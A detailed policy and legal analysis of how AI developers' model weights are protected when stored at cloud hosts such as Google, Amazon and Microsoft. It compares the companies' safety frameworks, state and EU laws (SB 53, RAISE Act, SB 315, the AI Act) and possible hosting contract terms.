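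Google's review before release might catch the problem, but it mainly assesses misuse by people who use the model. Google must assess the remaining risk before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, and Version 3.1 defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google", which plainly includes a customer's site. One factor in the assessment is the scope of the deployment, and Google DeepMind says that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than public ones. A deployment to a single government customer would count as small and private, even though that customer, unlike ordinary users of the Gemini app, has the weights in its building.

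Apple is a less certain case. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would build on Gemini. If such a model runs on Apple's own servers, Apple controls both the building and the machines, and Google can do less to protect the weights than it could at a site running Google's cloud software.

Whether the framework would apply depends on how Apple's model was made. Google DeepMind treats different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A copy of Gemini that Apple trained further would still count as Gemini, but a new, smaller model trained on Gemini's answers probably would not. The security recommendation would apply only if the model also reached one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model designed for a phone assistant might not.

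### "Trusting that the provider will not access the model"

In 2024, Stein-Perlman had compared Google DeepMind unfavourably with Anthropic, which had said almost a year earlier that it was introducing two-party control, so that nobody could open the weights alone. Shah doubted that Anthropic meant to claim that much. He expected that anyone using a cloud company was "trusting that the provider will not access the model", and was not securing the model against the provider. He added that cryptography could in principle protect the weights even from the provider, but that it was very expensive, so he doubted that anyone used it.

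Shah, a researcher at one of Claude's hosts, made this remark eighteen months before Habryka accused Anthropic of failing to protect Claude from them. Shah was guessing about other companies' practice, and Stein-Perlman replied that he knew little about the subject. Still, Shah identified a real limit of two-party control. A developer can require two of its own employees to approve every request for the weights, but an administrator at the host who can read the machine's memory does not need to make a request.

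As a general claim about hosting, it is largely right about the host company but less so about its employees. A host's own controls can give a developer some real protection against a single dishonest technician. But the developer is trusting the host to maintain those controls, and if the host does not, the developer has little to rely on except the contract, the law and the host's reputation.

How much a developer has to trust others also depends on who operates the model and who owns the machines. A developer that runs its model in its own data centres, as Google usually does with Gemini, does not have to trust an outside provider with copies of the model. When Gemini runs at a customer's site, Google has to trust the organisation that owns the building.

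Confidential computing, which processes data inside sealed hardware, has since weakened the point about cost. It adds much less overhead than schemes that compute on data without ever decrypting it, which remain very slow for large models. It reduces how far a developer must trust the host's administrators, but the developer must then rely on the chipmaker.

That reliance is awkward when the host and the chip maker are the same company. If another developer's model ran in a sealed area on a TPU, Google would have designed the hardware meant to keep Google out. An independent laboratory could examine the design, and the discovery of a hidden weakness would be very damaging to Google. But this still gives less assurance than an arrangement in which the host and the chip maker are separate companies that would have to cooperate to get at the weights.

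### Claude on Google's cloud

Google offers Claude through its Vertex AI service, so it may hold weights belonging to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. The Frontier Safety Framework does not require Google to protect them. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines frontier models partly by comparison with "other Google models" and describes the risks of "our models" throughout. The framework mentions other developers' models mainly to assess how much danger a Google release would add to what is already available.

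The process would also be hard to apply to Claude. Google decides on security after testing whether a model has reached a threshold, but the framework gives Google no role in testing models built by Anthropic, which has its own tests and thresholds. Nothing in the framework would prompt Google to increase its protection of a new version of Claude unless Anthropic told Google how dangerous the model was and what security it needed.

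Claude may well benefit from Google's framework in practice. If Google protects all its data centres with the same guards, monitoring and insider-risk teams, those measures also protect any copy of Claude there. Level 2+ is also broadly similar to Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments. Both are aimed at capable criminals and other non-state groups, though Level 2+ covers insiders without Anthropic's exception for people who have access. But Google has not said in the framework that it applies Level 2+ to customers' models, and it could change its general security without breaking any promise to Anthropic in that document.

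Level 2+ would in any case do little against the theft Habryka described, in which a senior executive at the host orders the theft. No version of the framework commits Google to separating the staff who run its cloud from those who build Gemini, or to keeping the Gemini staff away from a competitor's weights. Google may have such rules elsewhere, and it has strong commercial reasons to enforce them because it sells cloud services to its rivals.

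One can still argue that Google should apply its recommended security levels to Claude. Google says that every developer should give a model with dangerous cyber capabilities at least Level 2+ security, and that its own precautions are of limited value unless others take them too. Most developers can only urge their rivals to improve their security, but Google controls the buildings where copies of a rival's model may be kept, so it could give those copies much of the security it recommends.

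## What Amazon and Microsoft promise about models they host

Amazon and Microsoft build their own AI models and host other companies' models. Each has published a safety framework, but neither framework covers models that the company only hosts. Amazon also describes company-wide security controls that probably protect Claude and OpenAI's models too, but it does not promise other developers that it will maintain these controls.

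### Amazon's framework

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The framework uses the phrase "developed by Amazon" throughout and never mentions Bedrock. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, Amazon likewise applies the framework to Nova, its own family of models. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, but the 2025 text appears to be the latest.

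Amazon sets three thresholds for its own models, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and full automation of AI research. When a model reaches one, Amazon commits to security measures "designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights". It lists some that it already uses, including encrypted storage, isolated networks, and a requirement that engineers belong to an approved group and log in with a hardware token. If the safeguards prove inadequate, Amazon will not deploy the model.

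OpenAI's Astra would very probably cross Amazon's cyber threshold, which a model meets if it could enable someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. If Amazon had built Astra, its evaluation team would have had to report the result to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders would then have had to approve the protections before release. Amazon may have done something similar before it put Astra on Bedrock in September 2026, but its framework did not require it to.

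### Amazon's company-wide controls

An appendix to Amazon's framework is more useful to Anthropic and OpenAI than the framework's commitments, because it describes "existing baseline security controls" for Amazon's employees and services in general. These should include the staff and data centres behind Bedrock.

These controls would make the technician's theft much harder. Amazon lets only screened people in specific jobs into its data centres, and employees who don't work there every day must justify a temporary visit. It films and logs access and keeps the records for at least ten years. The people who build and run the data centres have no access to the software on the machines, so the technician could not simply log in and copy a model. Amazon also encrypts stored model data, so a stolen disk would be useless.

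The remaining threat is an attack on a running machine. Amazon says that all its machines for training and running AI models use the Nitro System, the design that a commenter cited against Habryka. It also says that its Graviton processors encrypt everything in memory. But Graviton is a general-purpose processor, and Amazon does not claim to encrypt the memory of the AI chips, where the decrypted weights are held while a model runs.

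The appendix is less reassuring about an administrator on the Bedrock team. Amazon says it has removed all human access to the machines behind several core services. It names four, including its key-management service and its virtual machines, but not Bedrock, although the list may be incomplete. For other services, operators normally use tools that give them no direct access to the machines. In an emergency they may get direct access after a check, and Amazon logs what they do.

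Amazon's rules on separating teams are relevant to Habryka's scenario, in which an executive orders the theft. Amazon gives engineers privileged access only to services they build or operate, so someone who works on Nova should not be able to access the Bedrock accounts that hold Claude. Google DeepMind's framework has no comparable rule. An executive in charge of both teams could try to change the permissions, but would need accomplices, because Amazon requires two people for its more sensitive operations and for every change to its software.

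All of this describes current practice. Amazon says that security for its own frontier models "will build on" these controls, but it says nothing equivalent about the models it hosts. It could weaken a control on Bedrock without breaking a commitment in the framework, and the framework doesn't require it to tell Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its name with an OpenAI document, was first issued in 2025 and reached its current version in February 2026. Microsoft states the framework's scope most clearly in an appendix, writing that it "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning the development of Microsoft's own models.

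The main text is a little more open to interpretation. Microsoft promises to screen "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws" for early signs of dangerous capabilities, and every model it screens gets "robust baseline security protection". Claude and Astra are presumably frontier models under those laws, so on a literal reading Microsoft has promised to give them that protection.

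The rest of the framework makes that reading hard to defend. Screening begins during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and Microsoft can hardly test Claude while Anthropic is still training it. Microsoft also has a separate rule for other companies' models, which would be largely redundant if the framework already covered them. Under that rule, Microsoft screens a model if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

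Hosting a model exactly as the developer delivered it would never trigger this rule, however dangerous the model was. If Microsoft retrained an OpenAI model on that scale, the framework would cover the new version but not the original, even if both ran in the same building. This makes some sense because Microsoft would have become a developer of the new version. But the original would have only the protection against theft that Microsoft had agreed with OpenAI or chosen to provide.

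For models it rates as High risk, Microsoft promises security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Its examples include encrypting the weights, giving access only to core research, safety and security teams, and, where appropriate, hiring outsiders to simulate a theft. Unlike Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, the promise has no exception for insiders who already have access, although "most" may apply to insider threats as well as cybercrime groups. Microsoft has hardly changed this passage since the 2025 version, which METR quoted.

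Microsoft is much vaguer about Critical models, its highest category. It promises them its strongest safeguards but says the practices need further work and the requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave. It also uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark, without naming a level, for "unreleased model weights," a phrase as ambiguous here as in OpenAI's governance framework.

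Microsoft says it can secure its models at every layer because it operates the infrastructure they run on. It also controls the building and the machines when Azure hosts Claude. Suppose a Microsoft technician works on two racks, one running a High-risk Microsoft model and the other an equally dangerous version of Claude. The same guards and cameras probably protect both, but Microsoft's public commitment to protect models from its own insiders covers only the Microsoft model.

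### Promises to ordinary cloud customers

Cloud companies usually divide security duties with their customers. The host secures the buildings, the machines and the software that isolates customers from one another, while the customer secures what it runs there and decides who may log in. A developer that rents machines to train a model is a customer, so the host's promises about customer data should cover the model's weights.

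On Bedrock, the developer is closer to a supplier than a customer. Only AWS can enter the accounts that hold the model, so it has to do both halves of the security work. AWS's public assurances are mostly for the customers who send questions to Claude, such as banks and software companies. In the *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Amazon states that Bedrock does not store or log prompts to Nova models or the models' answers, use them to train AWS models, or pass them to third parties. These assurances may comfort customers, but they have no bearing on who can copy the weights.

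AWS and Microsoft both say on their web pages that they keep hosted models separate from the models' developers, which protects customers' prompts. These pages are documentation, and they bind the host by contract only if an agreement incorporates them. An ordinary customer's binding terms are in its service agreement and, where European law applies to personal data, in a data-processing agreement. Both agreements cover the customer's own content, so a bank using Claude could not rely on them to complain if the model were stolen, because Claude belongs to Anthropic.

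| Statement | Legal form | Weights hosted for another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's framework, main text | Published policy | Outside its scope |
| Amazon's appendix on security | Description of current practice | Probably protected in fact, with no promise to the developer |
| Microsoft's framework | Published policy | Outside its scope unless Microsoft substantially fine-tunes the model |
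| AWS's pages on Bedrock | Product documentation | Describe who runs the accounts |
| Service and data-processing agreements | Contract with the customer | Relevant only if the developer is the customer and the weights are its content |
| Hosting agreement with the developer | Contract, mostly confidential | The likeliest place for a duty to protect the weights |

A developer can be both a customer of a cloud host and a supplier to it. Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's chips and also supplies Claude to Bedrock, so two sets of terms may apply to identical weights. If a technician stole the weights, the applicable terms might depend on whether they took the training copy or the Bedrock copy.

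### Hosts that build no frontier models

In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with frontier safety policies. The list did not include Oracle, one of OpenAI's Stargate partners, or CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI developers, though both may have published something since. They were absent because METR was listing policies that developers write about their own models, a practice that began in 2023 and that more companies agreed to adopt at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A company that only supplies machines has no dangerous model of its own to test, so such a policy would have nothing to apply to.

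Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks promise little to other developers, so a host's lack of a published framework matters less than it might seem. Oracle could offer Astra as much contractual protection as Amazon does without publishing anything. However, outsiders have even less information about a host that publishes nothing, while Amazon's appendix at least lists controls they can ask about.

### What the ratings measure

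Outside reviewers mostly compare frameworks by what developers promise about their own models. METR's comparison sorts quotations from the policies under nine headings, including the security of model weights, and gives no scores. Of the passages quoted under that heading, only Anthropic's refers to a partner's environment. Anthropic dropped that clause two months later, so a new edition based on the current policies might contain no such passage.

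Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for the research organisation SaferAI. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 51%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

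Stelling and colleagues treat security against theft as part of containment, which they define as information-security controls that stop anyone from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out. This definition would cover theft from a host's data centre as well as from the developer's offices, but it does not specify who controls the machines, and the study's main findings do not discuss hosts. The study also scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A high containment score for Amazon would therefore be evidence about its written promises for Nova, not a rating of Bedrock's security.

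The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) does not cover Amazon or Microsoft. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, chose nine companies mainly for the capability of their models. Seven reviewers graded the companies' safety frameworks using categories adapted from SaferAI, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Google also hosts Anthropic's Claude, but the index grades it only as a developer and has no category for hosting.

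The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. But a developer could test thoroughly whether its model can hack a bank and still know little about who can access the model at its host.

The Future of Life Institute has come closest to the subject in its background material. Its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition, sets the companies' policies beside a European code that calls for protecting models and "physical infrastructure" throughout a model's life. A reviewer might have taken that as a reason to ask about rented data centres, but the institute supplies legal texts as context and lets reviewers decide how much weight to give them. In 2026 it urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat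 from earlier commitments to pause development, but its main recommendations did not mention the lost clause on partners' systems.

Reviewers could check some of this without seeing a confidential contract, including whether a developer's framework expressly covers model copies held by hosts and whether the developer commits to obtaining an audit right. The institute already surveys companies to fill gaps in the public record, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered the latest survey. It covers whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

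## Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

Recent AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union put the duty to protect model weights on the model's developer. None requires a cloud host to protect another developer's weights. But the laws make some of a developer's published promises legally binding, so a theft at a host can put the developer in breach of the law.

If an administrator at a host copied the weights of a closed model (one that customers can use through an interface but cannot download), the developer's liability under the American laws would depend mainly on what it wrote in its framework. It would also depend partly on the meaning of "unreleased", which all three states use in their laws but do not define.

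### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

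A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That clause covers a host's administrator whether the administrator counts as internal or external, so the argument Habryka and Karnofsky had about insiders does not arise.

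The legislature did not specify how good the security must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer could satisfy the weights clause with a modest description of its security, as long as it did what it described.

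The duty to comply therefore makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. California can penalise a developer that promises to inspect its hosts' data centres every year and doesn't, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer promised only "appropriate" controls.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. A million dollars is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. SB 53 does not specify whether the same missing control at three hosts counts as one violation or three.

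The rule against false statements may have more practical effect. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In November 2025, before the law took effect, Clinton wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments. If a developer gave a similar assurance about its statutory framework today and it turned out to be false, the Attorney General could ask how the company had checked. A developer with no evidence from its hosts might struggle to show that the assurance was reasonable.

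SB 53 also limits what a developer can redact from the documents it requires. A contract with a third party is not a valid ground, although Anthropic allows itself to redact its Risk Reports to honour such contracts. The permitted grounds include the developer's own trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety, and national security. A developer could probably still redact most details of a host's defences on cybersecurity grounds, but it would have to describe the kind of redaction, justify it as far as it safely could, and keep the full text for five years.

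### Whether a model on sale is "unreleased"

As in OpenAI's governance framework, "unreleased" could mean that the weights are not public or, more narrowly, that the model has not launched. Under the narrower meaning, the clause would not cover many of the copies in other companies' data centres, because hosts such as Amazon hold them to sell access to models that have already launched.

The narrower meaning has some support in the text. When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that includes "the release date of the frontier model". "Release" here evidently means making the model available to customers.

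However, the weights clause covers unreleased weights, and a developer that sells answers through an interface keeps its weights private, so the clause appears to apply even after launch. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes such as use or copying, so if the legislature had meant the clause to stop at launch, it could have referred to models not yet deployed. Hardly anyone would call a confidential delivery of weights to one host a release, though a developer might argue that it is.

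The law's purpose also favours the broader meaning, and the legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes. The legislature defined catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, and a stolen copy is just as dangerous if the original is already on sale. The broader meaning is the better one, though a court could reasonably disagree.

The ambiguity matters less if a developer's framework clearly covers models on sale, because the law requires the developer to comply with the whole framework. But OpenAI and Microsoft, which wrote their governance frameworks partly with such laws in mind, both use the statutory phrase "unreleased model weights", so their commitments have the same ambiguity.

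### Hosts under the California law

A company that only rents out machines has no duties under SB 53. CoreWeave may supply the chips for a training run, but its customer trains the model.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have duties under the Act if they have trained models above the threshold, but each company's framework need only cover its own frontier models. It is difficult to read the Act as making Claude one of Amazon's models when Amazon stores and runs it. A framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds and decides whether to deploy a model, and those decisions about Claude are mainly Anthropic's. One could still argue for that reading, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's storage or use of "a frontier model", whoever trained it.

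A host could become the developer of a model by retraining it, but probably only if the host itself used more than 10²⁶ operations. Owning part of a developer would not make a host a developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, but SB 53 counts a company as an affiliate only where there is control, and it uses affiliates only to calculate revenue.

Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Employees who manage the relevant risks at Anthropic can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, and Anthropic must not retaliate. An administrator at a cloud host who noticed that Claude's weights were poorly guarded would probably not have this protection, although California's general whistleblower law might still protect them.

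### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and says it addresses the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law in December 2025. A promise about hosts would be easier to enforce in that framework than in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

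A company may not be able to make this separation simply by labelling a document voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Attorney General could therefore argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents.

Anthropic has a good argument that the penalty for breaking "its own" framework does not apply to its voluntary policy. The statute requires a developer to publish a framework covering ten listed subjects, and "its own" framework naturally refers to that document. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not in the statutory sense of a single incident that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If every voluntary policy were enforceable, companies would have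 a reason to publish less ambitious ones.

Even so, the voluntary policy has some legal significance. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not the statements appear in compliance documents. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty for falsely describing its hosts' controls in a Risk Report, even if no law required those controls.

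OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that access controls and inspections protect "hosting infrastructure". California could penalise OpenAI if that phrase includes Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres and nobody carried out the inspections. The Preparedness Framework has more detailed requirements for dangerous models, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, could argue that the law does not enforce them directly.

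Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no clause on partners' systems. To the extent that Google relies on the framework to comply with SB 53, it would be hard to argue that a theft from a customer's premises was a breach, particularly because Google can judge security below the framework's recommended level to be adequate.

Statutory frameworks are also harder to weaken quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic removed the clause on third-party environments from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its changelog did not mention the removal. A developer that removed a similar clause from its statutory framework without explanation would probably violate SB 53.

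### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an initial version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law and has the same clause on unreleased weights. It also defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model, not one that hosts it.

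New York requires more explanation than California. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas in California it must describe how the developer "approaches" it. If "unreleased" covers copies of weights kept with hosts, a developer that uses several hosts could hardly describe its security in detail without discussing them. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

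One passage in New York's legislation could apply to a host. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without the required filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, so New York could perhaps penalise AWS if Anthropic failed to file. But the statement covers matters such as the developer's name, address and owners, so the passage does not require AWS to secure the weights.

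The new office that administers the Act, part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask developers which companies hold their weights and what evidence they have about those companies' security, although the Act does not require it to ask.

### Illinois's independent audits

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Earlier drafts of New York's law also included audits, but lawmakers removed them, according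 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. If the framework covers model weights stored with cloud hosts, those materials should include the hosting contract and any security reports the developer received from the host.

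The auditor has no evident right to enter the host's buildings, read its logs or interview its staff. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which preceded the final text, required access for the auditor but did not require hosts to cooperate. The developer can hand over only what it has or can obtain. For a model on Bedrock, where the developer cannot see the logs, this may not be enough to show who opened the weights.

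An auditor could still put pressure on the host through the developer. Under the engrossed text, the auditor's report must assess internal controls, including whether the developer has empowered senior staff to carry out implementation by its employees and "its contractors". A host could well count as a contractor. The report must also describe any material deviations from the law and recommend any improvements. If a developer had promised controls at its hosts but could not produce evidence of them, the auditor would have good reason to report a deviation. To avoid that, the developer might well negotiate a right to audit its hosts.

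Confidentiality clauses in existing hosting contracts may make it difficult for developers to share the host's material with auditors. The Illinois legislation lets a developer restrict how the auditor handles sensitive material, for example by requiring the auditor to read it on the developer's premises, but it does not list a host's objection as a reason to withhold necessary material. A developer signing a hosting contract now should therefore reserve the right to show the host's security reports to an auditor.

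The developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, and a summary of the findings. The public might then learn that an auditor had examined security at hosts, even if the details remained secret. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, and again only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

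### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets its own security standard. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Following its own framework does not excuse a provider whose protection was inadequate.

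The "physical infrastructure" of a model most naturally includes the machines that run it, whoever owns them. Otherwise, a provider could avoid part of the duty by renting all its machines. Article 55 therefore gives clearer support than the American statutes for treating security at a host as the developer's own obligation. But whether protection is "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and a theft alone does not prove that it was inadequate.

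The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The host is usually a different company. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude under Anthropic's name. A host may become the provider of a new version if it retrains a model substantially, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction to decide when another company's model comes within scope.

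A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all signed it, Amazon and Microsoft as developers of their own models. Signatories promise to secure their models and the physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them, so the promise still covers a closed model after it goes on sale.

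METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is meant to help developers apply the Code. It lists encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insider threats among the required protections for unreleased weights, and "inappropriate infrastructure security" among the conditions a developer should consider when assessing risk. A developer following this approach would have to consider whether a model was riskier at one host than another.

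In the revised draft of November 2025, METR quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. Security at a training host such as CoreWeave therefore matters well before the model is released. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing it would give a thief little that is not already available. The exception will cover more closed models as open ones improve, but it is unlikely to cover a developer's newest and most capable model.

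Signatories to the Code set their own security goal, and the Code does not prescribe a RAND security level. METR uses SL3 in its example for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks, but notes that the Code does not require it. A signatory's goal must address insiders and non-state outside attackers. An administrator at a host should fall into one of those groups, although a provider could still argue about how much protection against that person is adequate.

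The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That threatens a large developer much more than California's $1 million penalty does.

An information request can reveal more about a host than testing the model can, because a model's answers contain no evidence of who can access its weights. The Commission could ask a provider for a list of hosts, the terms of their contracts and the evidence behind its claims about them, but the duty to answer would still fall on the provider. NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity directive, requires large cloud companies to manage risks to their own systems and report significant incidents. It directly obliges hosts to maintain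 general security, but not to protect weights to the standard in a developer's framework.

### One theft under four laws

The table shows how each law applies to the administrator who copies a closed model already on sale, assuming the law is in force and the host did not develop the model.

| Law | When the developer is in breach | Host's duty for these weights | Reporting the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
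| California's SB 53 | It broke its own framework | None | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | It broke its own framework | None for security | Within 72 hours, if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Illinois's SB 315 | It broke its own framework | None in the engrossed text | Within 72 hours, if the theft leads to death or injury |
| EU's AI Act | Its protection was inadequate | None under this Act | Within five days under the Code, even without injury |

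Suppose a developer promised that nobody could open its weights without a colleague's approval, wherever the weights were kept. If an administrator at the host could steal them alone because the host had no such control, and did so, the developer would be in breach under the American laws. If the developer had promised this control only for its own internal systems, the same theft would probably not violate its framework. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less about its hosts.

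The state might not learn of the theft for a long time. SB 53 treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", and the other two states use the same test. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies only to critical safety incidents. If the administrator sold the copy and a buyer used it in a fatal attack a year later, the developer would have to report the theft only then, and only if it discovered the connection.

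Even that duty depends on the developer learning of the theft. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. On Bedrock, those facts are likely to come from AWS. SB 53 lets any member of the public report an incident, so AWS could do so voluntarily, but the law does not require a host to tell either the state or the developer.

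The Code is stricter because it treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt. A signatory must report the breach to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it. The Commission could then ask how the administrator was able to copy the weights, and the developer would have to explain controls that the host operated.

The developer would no doubt blame the host. New York's legislation expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. This could help the developer if victims sued for damages, but it is not a clear defence to a penalty for breaking its own framework. It also does not give the developer a claim against the host. Any such claim would have to come from the hosting contract or general law.

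## How a developer could enforce security terms against a larger host

A hosting contract can give the developer a remedy after a theft and ways to help prevent one, such as a right to inspect the host's controls. But the developer has to persuade the host to accept such terms and then be willing to enforce them against a company that may be its supplier, investor and competitor.

### Terms a developer could ask for

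A flow-down clause works best when it names specific controls. A clause requiring two people to approve any access to the weights leaves less to dispute than one that only requires the host to follow the developer's safety framework. The two companies could disagree about what words like "highly protected" in the framework require, and the developer might rewrite it a year later. The flow-down clause also has to cover the host's own suppliers, because a host may rent its building or hire outside guards. Anthropic's internal review of major contracts would be a natural time to insist on such a clause.

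An audit right lets the developer check whether the host is meeting the agreed terms. Large hosts have too many customers to let each one inspect their data centres, so they usually offer reports from auditors they hire themselves, and these reports may not cover a developer's weights. A developer could instead ask for an independent auditor to answer specific questions, such as how many people can access the weights and whether any of them can do so alone. The contract should also set a deadline for fixing any problems the auditor finds.

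A duty to report incidents matters most where the developer has no logs of its own, as on Amazon Bedrock. The main question is what starts the reporting deadline. If the host must report only confirmed thefts, it can spend weeks investigating while the thief sells copies. Requiring it to report every suspicion will cause many false alarms, but that is probably the better choice for something as valuable as model weights. The host should also have to preserve its logs and the affected machines so that the developer can work out what happened.

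Developer-held keys depend less on the host's cooperation than any other term does. The developer can stop an encrypted model from starting on a new machine by refusing to release the key. Machines already running the model should need permission at short intervals to continue. But unless confidential computing prevents the host from reading the decrypted weights, the host may already have a usable copy by the time the developer refuses the key.

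Suspension lets the developer halt the service until the host repairs a fault. On Bedrock, AWS would have to carry out the suspension itself. The contract should also reduce the developer's minimum payments during a suspension, or the developer will be paying for machines it does not trust. Termination ends the contract. Before agreeing to termination, a developer would want a transition period for moving customers and proof that the host had deleted every copy of the model.

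Damages compensate the developer after the host breaks the contract. The loss from a stolen model is hard to prove, since nobody knows how many customers the developer would otherwise have kept. The two companies can agree on a sum in advance, and courts generally enforce it if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. But damages go to the developer, even though the public may be most at risk from a stolen model. A court order against using the stolen copy could be more useful, if the developer knows who has it and the court can enforce the order against them.

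### AWS's standard terms

AWS's public Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, shows what a host offers customers who don't negotiate. Companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI have almost certainly negotiated better terms.

AWS promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, and not to access or use that content except to provide the service or comply with the law. If a developer rents machines and its weights count as its content, a theft ordered by an AWS executive would break the second promise directly. The technician's case is harder because AWS could argue that its measures were reasonable and that the technician acted against its instructions. The agreement's provisions on security, termination and liability do not give customers a right to inspect a data centre or require AWS to report a break-in.

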